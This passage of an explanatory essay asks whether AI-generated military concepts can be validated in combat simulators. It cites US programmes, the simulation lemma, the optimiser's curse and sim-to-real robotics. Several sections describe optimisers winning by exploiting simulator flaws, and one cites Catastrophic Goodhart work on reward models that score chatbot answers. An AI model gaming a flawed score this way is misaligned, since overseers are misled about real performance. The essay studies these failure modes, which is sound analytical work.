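# Can simulated combat validate military concepts designed by AI?

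## Operational concepts, combat simulation and the gap between them

Combat simulation uses computer models, games and exercises to study combat without going to war. Armed forces use it to train commanders, compare weapons before buying them and try out plans. In the 2020s the United States began to combine it with artificial intelligence (AI). Software generates ways of fighting, and a computer model of combat plays them out and scores them. This can run thousands of simulated battles before a real brigade could begin a field exercise. But a design's success in the model doesn't show that it would win in a war, and the differences between the two hurt some designs far more than others.

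### Concepts, tactics and courses of action

An operational concept is a general scheme for how a force will fight a campaign or a type of battle. Echevarria (2016), in *Operational Concepts and Military Strength*, calls such concepts "generic schemes of maneuver" and counts AirLand Battle, which became the foundation of US doctrine in 1982, among the successful ones. Its purpose was to stop a Soviet-style attack in Central Europe by a larger army without a long war of attrition. Planners expected the attackers to come in successive waves, or echelons. Tanks and mechanised infantry would block and channel the first echelon while helicopters and aircraft attacked the command posts of the second and third.

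A tactic is smaller than an operational concept. US doctrine, as quoted by The Lightning Press, defines tactics as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other", and places them in battles, engagements and small-unit actions. A helicopter crew that hovers behind a ridge, rises to fire a missile and drops out of sight again is using a tactic, and could use it under AirLand Battle or a quite different concept.

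A course of action is a specific plan for one situation. A commander's staff normally prepares several, the commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into orders. An example is "Two helicopter battalions attack the headquarters at the river crossing at 04:00 while an armoured brigade holds the valley to the west."

An operational concept is much harder to test than a course of action, because it has to work in battles that nobody has yet described, while a course of action has to work once, against an enemy whose position the staff believes it knows. According to Echevarria, the US joint process puts each new concept through wargames and workshops and takes 18 to 24 months to approve one. Echevarria also calls the process "decidedly subjective", because the preferences of the army, navy and air force influence the result. Using a machine to score thousands of options may not remove that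 subjectivity, since people from the same services still choose what it scores.

### Simulations, wargames and exercises

The US military sorts its simulations by whether the people and the equipment in them are real. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) traces this scheme to the early 1990s, when a Pentagon advisory board said that "everything is simulation except combat".

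In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. The pilot is a set of rules, the aircraft a set of equations and the ground a digital map. Analysts set up the forces and their orders, and the program then calculates who detects whom, who fires and who dies, often with a random draw for each shot. The clock can run faster than real time because no human has to keep up, so an AI system that needs thousands of trials will usually run them in a constructive simulation. In a virtual simulation, a real pilot sits in a simulated jet, so the simulation has to run in real time.

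A wargame is a contest in which players make the decisions, while rules, umpires or models decide the results. One's own side is conventionally called Blue and the enemy Red. In the traditional form, officers move forces on a map and an umpire judges each clash. According to DefenseScoop, the US Air Force has complained that such games rely on static scenarios and manual adjudication. Software can take over the players' job or the umpire's. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps tournament, due to run from December 2026 to April 2027, in which human players face an AI opponent that generates and adapts its own courses of action. The tournament uses a commercial wargame as the battlefield. The Air Force wants to go further and have AI agents represent "every entity" in a game, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.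 A wargame in which agents hold every role and a model judges every clash is, in effect, a constructive simulation with more intelligent simulated people.

Live exercises put real people and equipment in the field against a mock enemy. Lasers and sensors typically replace bullets, and umpires decide the outcomes that the sensors cannot determine. Engines actually break down and soldiers get lost, but nobody is trying to kill them, and troops from the same army or an allied one usually play the enemy.

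### What "AI-designed" means in practice

AI designs military concepts in a loop. A program proposes a way of fighting, and a simulator plays it out, usually many times because chance affects each run. Each candidate gets a score, such as targets destroyed minus aircraft lost, and the program keeps or alters the best ones and tries again. The program may be a language model that writes plans in words, a search algorithm that changes routes and timings, or an agent that improves by playing against copies of itself. People still choose the scenario, the scoring rule and the permitted moves, so they settle much of the design before the search begins.

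Several American programmes combine AI with simulated combat to develop and evaluate military plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on Thunderforge, a planning system meant to help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. In August 2026 the software company Code Metal announced an $80 million contract for WarMatrix, which uses AI to drive AFSIM, an established military simulator. According to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*, the platform is intended to let users develop and evaluate courses of action in hours instead of months. Even if the company delivers that speed, it would not show how well the plans would work outside AFSIM.

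These efforts follow official policy. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set up seven "pace-setting projects" for military AI. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and link it more closely to equipment development and operations. The Department did not state a budget for it. Another, Swarm Forge, is a competition that pairs elite combat units with technology companies to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with and against AI. The Secretary of War also told the armed forces to redesign their operational concepts as though today's AI had existed when officers first wrote them.

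The closest thing to an AI designer in this portfolio is a planned "tactics engine" from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *DISCORD* (2026), the notice for a programme that implements Ender's Foundry, describes an engine that would combine live sensor data with high-fidelity simulation. DARPA wants it to produce a wide range of strategies instead of a single best one, partly so that an enemy cannot predict which one a commander will pick. FedOps, a site that carries federal contract notices, gives the programme's length as 24 months. Proposals were due in July 2026, so a finished engine is unlikely before the second half of 2028.

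These projects mostly aim to produce tactics and courses of action. A machine-designed operational concept on the scale of AirLand Battle would go beyond these, and the evidence for it would have to cover more.

Swarm Forge starts with hardware in the field. In its call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) concedes that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use cheap robots in large numbers. It plans quarterly events called Crucibles, at which soldiers and engineers develop equipment and tactics together under realistic conditions. Companies had to fly at least four small drones at once, from more than one maker, with poor or jammed communications. The first Crucible took place in June 2026, and Lockheed Martin says its own swarm software succeeded there in both attack and defence.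 Engineers can learn a good deal about radio links and software by flying four drones over a test site, but much less about what four hundred would achieve against an army that shoots back.

### Validating a model and validating a concept

Validating a model means showing that it matches the real world well enough for a stated use. For example, engineers might compare the distance at which a simulated radar detects an aircraft with the distance they measure on a test range. If the two agree, the engineers have validated the model for predicting detection, but not for predicting when an infantry company will flee.

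Validating a concept means showing that a force using it will get the results the concept's designers expect. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO ACT CDE Handbook* (2021), a guide for the alliance's concept developers, treats a new concept as an "untested hypothesis". Experiments should validate it "with reasonable confidence" before it guides decisions about what capabilities the alliance needs.

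A concept can fail even when the model is right about every weapon, because the troops cannot carry it out or because it depends on the one thing the modellers got wrong. A concept chosen with a crude model can still work if it leaves generous margins for error. A win in a simulator therefore supports the claim that the concept should succeed if war resembles the model in the respects on which the concept depends. Further runs of the same simulator cannot establish that war does resemble the model in those respects.

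American officials use "validate" for different procedures. CDAO promises "validated swarm packages", including tactics, within 90 days, with validation based on field events. In *All Players*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit says that the Department cannot "rehearse, validate and iterate" its operational plans at the scale and speed of modern war, and asks industry for a shared virtual battlespace for more than 100 players. The FedOps notice for DISCORD mentions explainable results that commanders can validate, presumably by checking them against their own judgement. Field trials, simulator rehearsals and experienced officers' opinions are all useful, but they rule out different mistakes.

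### The reality gap and its four military parts

Robotics researchers have the most developed vocabulary for this problem because they routinely train machines in simulation and then run them in a laboratory. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap, for which the paper gives a formula, is the difference between how well a given policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) performs in simulation and how well it performs in reality. For war, "policy" can be replaced with "concept" in this definition.

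The size of the difference between simulation and reality need not match the resulting loss in performance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a perfect simulator is neither possible nor necessary, since a robust policy can survive large differences between the two environments. But a tiny error in the model can ruin a policy that depends on it. They add that the reality gap consists of many smaller gaps. For combat, it is useful to sort these into four groups.

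The first gap is in physics and terrain, where the robotics list applies almost unchanged. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a real motor is weaker than the simulated one. Parts wear and loosen. Air turbulence is so sensitive to starting conditions that even an exact model could not reproduce a given gust. Armies also face mud, dust in engines and foliage that hides vehicles from sensors. Engineers can measure much of this in peacetime, using their own equipment on similar ground.

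The second group is what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. He meant the accidents, delays, fear and confusion that separate real war from war on paper. He compared them to the troubles of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages of his journey before nightfall, but finds no fresh horses at the post station, then bad roads and darkness. Each obstacle is trivial, but together they delay him badly. Any one of the thousands of people in an army can cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make all of them worse at their jobs.

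Modellers can add breakdowns and late arrivals at random, but real problems tend to occur together. The rain that stops the fuel trucks also grounds the helicopters and tires the infantry. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same weakness on a smaller scale, in simulators that treat uneven ground as simple random noise and so fail to capture how real disturbances cluster and compound. Friction has also been grounds for rejecting a whole concept. Echevarria writes that in 2008 General James Mattis shelved Effects-Based Operations, an American scheme for choosing a desired effect on the enemy and working back to the strikes that would produce it, as contrary to war's unpredictable nature.

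A concept can also depend on the adversary's choices. AirLand Battle relied on a template of how Soviet forces ought to attack, and its timing depended on the distances between their echelons. Echevarria judges that a significant departure from that template would have badly disrupted the concept, though it might not have failed outright. Planners thought such a departure very unlikely, but the Warsaw Pact never attacked, so they never found out whether they were right. The concept's success came against Iraq in 1991. Unlike terrain, an enemy who has seen a concept at work will look for an answer to it, and a simulator contains only the answers that its builders, or its AI opponent, came up with.

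The last item is deception. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy equipment and false radio traffic, to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come at Calais. Deception is treated separately from the adversary's other choices because a simulated Red may manoeuvre brilliantly while the simulated Blue still sees where every Red unit is. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish errors in how a simulated world moves from errors in what its sensors report. In their terms, deception is a sensor error that somebody creates on purpose. A planning tool that takes in live sensor data also takes in the decoys. DARPA seems aware of this danger, since it asks for strategies that adversaries "cannot poison".

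The four differ in how much can be learned about them before a war. Trials can measure the physics, and exercises reveal some of the friction. Evidence about an enemy's choices is mostly indirect, and an enemy with a good deception plan has good reason to hide it until it is needed.

### What depends on the answer

The British Army first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. German armoured divisions did not use them to decide a campaign within weeks until May 1940. The need for better engines and radios explains part of the delay, but armies also spent much of that time working out what to use tanks for.

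If simulation is enough to validate a concept, that second kind of delay could shrink to the time the computation takes. A country with a new weapon, or just a better search program, could arrive at a mature way of using it before its rivals had seen it in action. Otherwise, the delay will depend on how long trials and combat take, however fast computers become. The counterinsurgency methods that American units used in Iraq developed in this slower way. Echevarria describes how officers and sergeants learned by trial and error and passed on what worked, and how some units were applying the methods by 2004 and 2005, well before the official doctrine appeared.

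The January 2026 strategy prepares for both possibilities. The Department of War holds that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it is funding faster simulation. It also says it will measure success through continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. Each possibility may turn out to be only partly true. A simulator might be enough to work out how a swarm of drones should divide up its targets, but not to predict how the enemy will respond to the swarm.

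## Why optimising in an imperfect simulator overstates results

A search program that tries thousands of concepts in a simulator reports the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if the simulator underrates concepts as often as it overrates them, because an overrated concept is more likely to score highest. The size of the overstatement depends on the simulator's errors and how they are spread across the concepts. The overstatement is worse if the enemy can do things that the simulator leaves out, and better statistics cannot correct for those omissions.

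### Performance in simulation and in reality

Let π stand for a concept or any other policy. Its expected performance, J(π), is its average total score over many plays. Write Jₛ(π) for the average in the simulator and Jᵣ(π) for the average in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues write the performance gap as an absolute difference:

performance gap = |Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)|

A robot can repeat a task a hundred times, which gives a fair estimate of Jᵣ. An army that fights one campaign sees only one of the outcomes that Jᵣ averages over, so Jᵣ remains uncertain even after a war.

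Because the formula takes the absolute value, it treats underestimates and overestimates of a concept's performance alike. The two may be equally likely if somebody picks a concept without looking at its score, but picking it for a high score makes overestimates more common.

### How small errors compound

The basic result linking a simulator's errors to the performance gap is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It takes one fixed policy and runs it in two worlds, the model and the real one. Both worlds must contain the same possible situations and the same available actions, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. In every situation, the model may get the reward wrong by at most r and may put at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next situation. With p at 0.01, the model's forecast of the next step is 99 per cent right, whatever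 has happened so far. Then, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the result (with slightly different symbols),

|Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)| ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It can also be read as the chance that the campaign continues after each step, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the campaign's average length. Errors in the reward only add up. Errors about what happens next do more damage, which is why the second term contains a square. One wrong step puts the simulated force somewhere the real force is not, and every later reward then comes from that wrong position.

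Lobel and Parr showed that the original formula overstates the possible gap. After t steps, the simulated and real forecasts still overlap by at least (1 − p)ᵗ, so they differ by at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1. Their tighter limit is 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and they built a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. If p = 0.01 and the rewards have no error, the gap can be at most about 8 per cent of the highest possible score in a campaign that averages ten steps, and 50 per cent in one that averages a hundred. For campaigns of fixed length, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler limit on the error, which is the number of steps times the one-step error, up to a maximum of 1.

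Lobel and Parr also bound the loss from choosing the best policy in an inaccurate model and using it in the real world. The chosen policy's real value falls short of the truly best policy's by at most twice the value error. In the worst case, the model's estimate is too low by the full error for the truly best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one.

These are upper limits, and actual errors often partly cancel. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that error growing in proportion to the length of the task is the best one can hope for in general. It attributes faster growth in learned models to one-step errors that are larger than the theory allows. One practical answer is to keep simulated sequences short, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a limit of about ten steps, but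 a test of a concept for a whole campaign can't be kept that short.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p for a war. The lemma requires a limit that holds in every situation, and nobody has data on the situations that arise only when a force uses the new concept. Engineers also tend to measure errors in units like metres and minutes rather than as misplaced probability. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a limit for errors measured in such units, but only for systems that do not magnify small differences too quickly.

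Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in the RAND report *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied a simple model in which commanders commit reinforcements according to the state of the battle. They found that strengthening one side sometimes gave it a worse result, and traced this to mathematical chaos, in which small changes can have large effects. The same problem appeared in larger, more detailed models. A common defence of such models is that they can rank options even if they cannot predict outcomes. The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that this ranking works only if extra strength never hurts. Adding chance events to the model changes the effect, but Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the consequences depend on where the modeller puts the randomness and how much. Real battles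 may have similar tipping points, though probably not in the same places. A program that searches finely enough can therefore settle on a concept that wins only because of where the model's tipping points lie.

### The optimiser's curse

The simulation lemma covers a fixed policy. Choosing among many policies adds another bias, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described for business decisions. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Every estimate is right on average, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 when the true values lie one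 standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they lie three apart.

A machine that designs concepts compares far more than three. Suppose it compares 10,000, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best has a true value of about 3.85. The simulator reports each candidate's true value plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest score is about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half the highest score is error, and the candidate that earned it has a true value of about 2.7.

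With an error of 3, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or 3.16. The winner now scores about 12.2, but only a tenth of the spread comes from true value, so it is worth about 1.2. The same arithmetic gives the results for a search over only 100 candidates:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of model error | Winner's score in simulation | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
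| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

The winning score is inflated in every row, and by far the most with the worse simulator. A spectacular result in simulation can therefore be a sign of a poor simulator. The search still helped, even with the worse simulator, because it found a better concept than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average.

The table also suggests that money is better spent on improving the simulator than on testing more candidates. Testing 100 candidates in the better simulator yields a better concept than testing 10,000 in the worse one. Matching that result in the worse simulator would take roughly 50 million candidates.

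Smith and Winkler's remedy is to reduce each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In this example, that means dividing the score by 1 plus the square of the error, which turns 5.4 into 2.7 and 12.2 into 1.2. The correction can change the ranking only if the simulator is less reliable for some concepts than for others. A conventional concept that scores 3 with an error of 0.5 is worth about 2.4 after the correction, twice as much as a radical one that scores 12 with an error of 3. However, the analyst has to know the size of the error, which can't be measured with the simulator alone.

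Robotics has a closely related idea. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an engineer who does not know a robot's exact masses and friction. The engineer draws n simulators with different values and picks the policy with the best average score across them. The simulation optimisation bias is the difference between two quantities:

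bias = (expected best average score over the n simulators) − (best expected score over all possible simulators)

This bias is never negative. Averaged over random samples of simulators, the truly best policy gets its true expected score, and the winner in each sample scores at least as high as that policy does there. Muratore and colleagues give the example of someone in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to fly as low as possible. If most of the practice shots happen to be on Mars, the chosen setting will suit Mars and look better than it would over both planets. Drawing more simulators shrinks the bias, provided the real robot comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

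### Accurate models that still mislead

Even a thoroughly tested model can be subject to the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this on a proposal to assign refugees to cities by algorithm so that more of them find jobs. They built artificial data that resembled the real case, except that no way of assigning people could do better than chance. They then fitted a model, used it to choose assignments and used the same kind of model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was about 60 per cent, which is within the range of published estimates for the real problem, 22 to 75 per cent.

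Optimising in a simulator can overstate results even when the simulator's model fits nearly all the data. For example, an outcome might improve steadily as a treatment increases, then drop to zero near the end of the scale. A straight line would fit nearly all the data very well, but an optimiser following that line would choose the end of the scale, where the line predicts almost the best possible result and the true result is zero. For an armoured force, the treatment might be its speed of advance, which helps until the tanks outrun their fuel supply.

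Splitting the data in half and checking the choice with a second model did not help either, because both models fitted the same straight line. A defence ministry would have the same problem if a second office checked a winning concept in another simulator built on the same assumptions. Outside defence, Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 articles in the journal *Management Science* reporting gains from such decisions had estimated the gains with a model, and 35 of those had used the same model that made the choice. They prefer to estimate gains from the real outcomes of randomly assigned decisions, which military history does not offer.

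### Heavy-tailed and shared errors

The table is based on normally distributed errors, which are very rarely large. Simulators can also contain flaws that few concepts trigger but that greatly raise the scores of those that do. Suppose one of the 10,000 candidates triggers a flaw that adds 50 points to its score. It will win regardless of its true value, which on average will be 0, the same as that of a concept picked at random.

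Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They model a score as true value plus an independent error. What happens to the true value as one accepts only higher and higher scores depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error has a heavy tail and true value a lighter one, an extreme score is almost always due to a huge error. Stricter selection then drives the expected true value of the accepted options back to the average of all options. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps yielding better options.

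Whether errors in combat simulators have light or heavy tails is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score the answers of AI chatbots and found scores consistent with light tails, but a combat simulator is a very different program. Many military scores, such as the share of targets destroyed, have a ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. Even so, a concept that reaches 100 per cent by exploiting a flaw in the simulator will rank above one that reaches 80 per cent without doing so. Their result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, which they think is often false in practice. The two could easily be linked in war, because a really original concept takes a force into situations that the modellers had little reason to study. The simulator may therefore be least accurate for the most original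 concepts.

Similar concepts also tend to share errors. If the simulator overrates every candidate by the same amount, the ranking is still correct and only the scores are wrong. More likely, only some candidates share an error. For example, a simulator that makes helicopters too hard to shoot down will overrate every concept that depends on them. Suppose the 10,000 candidates fall into 100 families of 100, and each family shares one error, with a standard deviation of 3 across families. If true values vary independently from concept to concept, the simulator still compares the members of a family fairly. The winner scores about 10 and has a true value of about 2.7. But if the members of a family are also equally good in reality, the program has compared only 100 distinct ideas, even if it reports 10,000 designs. The winner then scores 7.9 and has a true value of 0.8, as in the third row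 of the table.

### What more runs can and cannot remove

Each simulated battle includes chance events, so the average of a few runs is noisy. More runs reduce this noise. *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) separates it from the error that comes from having too little real-world data to set the simulator's inputs. The two behave quite differently as computing gets cheaper. If model error has variance m² and a single run has variance s², the average of n runs has an error variance of

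m² + s²/n

Only the second part depends on n. In the earlier example of 10,000 concepts with m = 1 and s = 3, the winner is worth about 1.2 after one run each, 2.66 after 100 runs each, and 2.72 after infinitely many. Beyond 100 runs each, extra runs do little more than make the simulator's answer more precise, and an analyst who reports a narrow margin of error may convince people that the concept itself is well tested.

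Reducing m requires information from outside the simulator. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, study how to divide a budget between running a simulator and gathering real data for its inputs in order to pick the best of several designs. In their set-up, all designs share the same inputs, so one new measurement can improve the estimate for every design whose result depends on it. For example, a field test of a jammer's range would give more accurate scores for all concepts that rely on radio.

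### An enemy with moves the model lacks

Unlike the errors discussed so far, Red responds to Blue's choice, so how reliably a simulated victory predicts a real one depends on how the simulator represents Red.

The simplest simulators give Red a fixed script, and the search finds Blue's best reply to it. That reply can score very high against the script and be useless against any other. Military planners have long known this danger. Haywood (1954) explained in *Military Decision and Game Theory* that US doctrine told commanders to choose the course of action that promised the most given the enemy's capabilities, and he saw a close parallel with game theory, which was then new.

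In game theory, the cautious choice is to play an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives a side the best result it can guarantee, whatever its opponent does. AI systems that improve by playing against themselves are often designed to approximate such a strategy. But the guarantee holds only against moves that the model contains.

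Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, give a small example. Blue has two moves and Red has four, and the numbers are what Blue gains:

| | Red plays a | Red plays b | Red plays c | Red plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue plays A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Blue plays B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model contains only Blue's move B and Red's move c. Blue plays B and gets 5, which is also the least B can earn in the full game. Somebody then improves the model by adding Blue's move A, which earns 8 against c, so Blue switches to A. In the full game, Red answers A with d, and Blue gets 0. Adding A raised Blue's score in the model from 5 to 8 but lowered its guaranteed score in the full game from 5 to 0.

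Adding Red moves to the model can also lead Blue to a worse strategy. If the model contains only Red's moves a and b, Blue has many equilibrium strategies, all of which guarantee at least 3.75 in the full game. With c added, Blue's only equilibrium strategy guarantees about 3.3, because c makes A look more attractive while the model still lacks the Red move that counters A.

Waugh and colleagues found the same thing in a poker game with six cards, small enough to solve exactly. They gave a computer player four of the twelve possible bet sizes. When the opponent in the model had all twelve, the player's strategy could lose at most 0.4 thousandths of a bet per hand to a perfect opponent. When the opponent in the model also had only four, that figure rose to 94 thousandths. Giving the player all twelve sizes against the limited opponent raised it slightly further, to 103. They also proved that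 adding options for one's own side does no harm as long as the model contains every move the opponent has. In these games, at least, including all of the opponent's options mattered much more than including many of one's own.

Waugh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the team that solved the largest model generally won the annual computer poker competitions of the time. Larger models may therefore help on the whole, even though a particular improvement might not. Large games still cannot be solved exactly, according to *Abstraction Agent* (2026), so programs work with simplified versions. Brown and Sandholm observe in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that some moves must be left out to solve the game, but it is hard to know which ones matter without solving it first.

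War, unlike poker, has no complete list of legal moves. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, analyses players who do not know that their list of moves is incomplete. In one example, a manager can do a job alone or delegate it to an agent. The manager knows of two actions the agent could take, and delegating is clearly better if those are the only ones. The agent also has a third action, which gives the agent a payoff of 10 and the manager 0. The manager reasons correctly from the known actions, delegates and gets nothing. The manager discovers the third action only after the agent takes it, and does the job alone next time.

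Schipper distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds possibilities that a player had never thought of. Playing a simulator millions of times produces a great deal of learning. It can also reveal surprising combinations of the moves that the programmers put in, and a strong AI opponent is useful for finding them, but it cannot reveal a weapon, trick or political decision that the program has no way to represent. Schipper quotes the economist George Shackle, who complained in 1972 that game theory had removed surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war".

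### Optimising over many models

If one simulator is unreliable, analysts can use many and look for a concept that does well in all of them. They can maximise either the average score across the simulators, as robotics engineers do in a technique called domain randomisation, or the worst score.

Averaging works well when the simulators' errors are independent. If ten simulators each have an error of 3, their average has an error of 0.95, and the top-scoring of the 10,000 concepts is worth about 2.8 instead of 1.2. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) shows theoretically that a policy trained over many simulators can come close to the real optimum on longer tasks too. Its loss grows more slowly than the length of the task if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly.

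Military simulators are unlikely to have independent errors. Their builders use the same test-range data, read the same intelligence reports and often served in the same forces. If half of each simulator's error variance is common to all ten, the winner is worth about 1.6, and adding a thousand more simulators would hardly raise that. The theory also assumes that reality resembles at least one simulator in the set. This is reasonable for the friction of a robot's joint or the depth of mud on a road, where engineers can choose a range wide enough to include the true value.

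Maximising the worst score protects against every model in the set, however likely each one is. But the wider the set, the more the search favours concepts that risk little and achieve little. The protection also covers only what the set includes. In Waugh and colleagues' example, a thousand models with different numbers under a, b and c would still leave out d.

A general staff usually holds troops, fuel and time in reserve for the unforeseen. These reserves are most useful when something happens that nobody planned for. In a simulator that can't produce such events, reserves are less useful than they would be in war, so an optimiser can score higher by using them.

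## Robots and aircraft moved from simulation to the real world

Robotics provides the best measurements of how well simulator results carry over to the real world, because a robot can attempt the same task many times in both. Researchers have made this comparison with wheeled robots, robot arms and racing drones. The US Air Force has also flown real fighter aircraft with AI programs developed in simulation. Many of these transfers worked, but in the best-documented successes, engineers also used data from the real machine to correct the simulator or adjust the program.

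### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues group the causes of the reality gap under dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how things move. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, although real robot arms bend and vibrate under load. Contact between objects is especially hard to model because real surfaces deform and can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, a simulator usually reduces contact to a few points and a simple friction rule, so a simulated gripper may hold an object that a real one would drop. Even with the right equations, somebody has to supply the masses and friction coefficients, some of which are hard to measure and change with use. The simulator also advances time in small steps, and the resulting errors accumulate over a long task.

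The survey also lists simulated humans under dynamics. Real people respond to context and often act irrationally, while simulated people mostly follow set paths or react to the robot by simple rules, so a program can learn to exploit their predictability. This weakness matters more in a combat simulator than in a simulated warehouse, where only a few people walk past the robot. People make up both armies in a war, so the weakness affects almost everything a combat simulator calculates.

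Sensing errors arise because simulated sensors produce cleaner data than real ones. Many simulated cameras leave out lens flare and the distortion that occurs when a camera reads an image line by line. Simulators also tend to add noise that is independent from one reading to the next, while real sensor errors depend on light, temperature and movement, and can persist. A program can average out the simulated noise within a few readings, but averaging does little to reduce a constant error.

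Actuation is the step from a command to a movement. Simulated motors typically deliver the requested force at once, while real ones lag. Manufacturers also build in filters and limits that they often keep secret. Much the same happens when an order reaches a battalion late and its officers only half understand it.

System design covers all the other differences in how engineers set up simulated and real trials. Real radio links delay and lose messages, and real robots have safety cut-outs that simulated ones lack. A simulated trial can start with every object in exactly the right place, and its scoring can use information that no real robot could obtain.

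### How engineers reduce the gap or work around it

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can train the robot's program to cope with an inaccurate one. They usually do both.

System identification is the most direct way to improve a simulator. Engineers make the real machine perform known actions, record what happens and adjust the simulator until the simulated machine responds the same way. They can match delays and control rates as well as masses and friction. However, several settings may fit the same recording. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that pushes a block across a table. If the block resists, it may be heavy, the table may be rough, or both. All these settings reproduce the push, but they would give different predictions for lifting the block.

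If the simulator's equations are wrong, no setting will make it match real movements. Engineers can then train a second model, called a residual model, on the differences between simulated and real movements and add its output to the simulator as a correction.

In real-to-sim modelling, software turns photographs or scans of a real room into a three-dimensional copy, estimates the physical properties of its objects and works out which parts can move, such as doors and drawers. Current methods reproduce a scene's appearance very well but are less reliable at inferring from video how its parts move.

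Domain randomisation makes a program robust to the gap between simulation and reality without narrowing the gap itself. Before each practice run, the computer draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction, delay, lighting and sensor noise from ranges the engineers have chosen. A program that relies on one exact value will fail in most runs, so training favours programs that work across the whole range. Some versions widen the ranges as the program improves, and others use real data to set them. In a related method, adversarial training, a second program learns to apply the disturbances that most impair the first one's performance.

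Real recordings are accurate but scarce, so training on mixed data supplements them with a much larger number of simulated ones, which are biased. One version gives less weight to simulated experience in situations where the simulator is known to differ from reality.

Engineers can also restrict the robot to slow, gentle movements, for which errors in the model matter less, but the robot then performs worse. The military equivalent would be to prefer concepts that keep to familiar situations, which would rule out many of the original ideas that people hope to get from an AI designer.

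Aljalbout and colleagues condense this advice into six steps. The first four are to build the simulator and train the policy in it. The fifth is to test the policy in the real environment, and the sixth is to adjust the simulator based on the results and train again. Even the standard method of learning in simulation therefore includes repeated real-world trials.

### Whether simulators rank methods correctly

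Defenders of combat models argue that a simulator can rank options correctly even if its scores are wrong. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this idea in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) with a small wheeled robot navigating a room. They trained nine navigation programs entirely in simulation, varying the type of camera and the training conditions. They then placed cardboard obstacles in a real room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it and loaded the scan into the simulator, so that each program could attempt the same journeys in both. Each program made three attempts at each of five journeys in three different layouts, for a total of 405 real runs. These took about 40 hours, while the same number of simulated runs took less than a minute.

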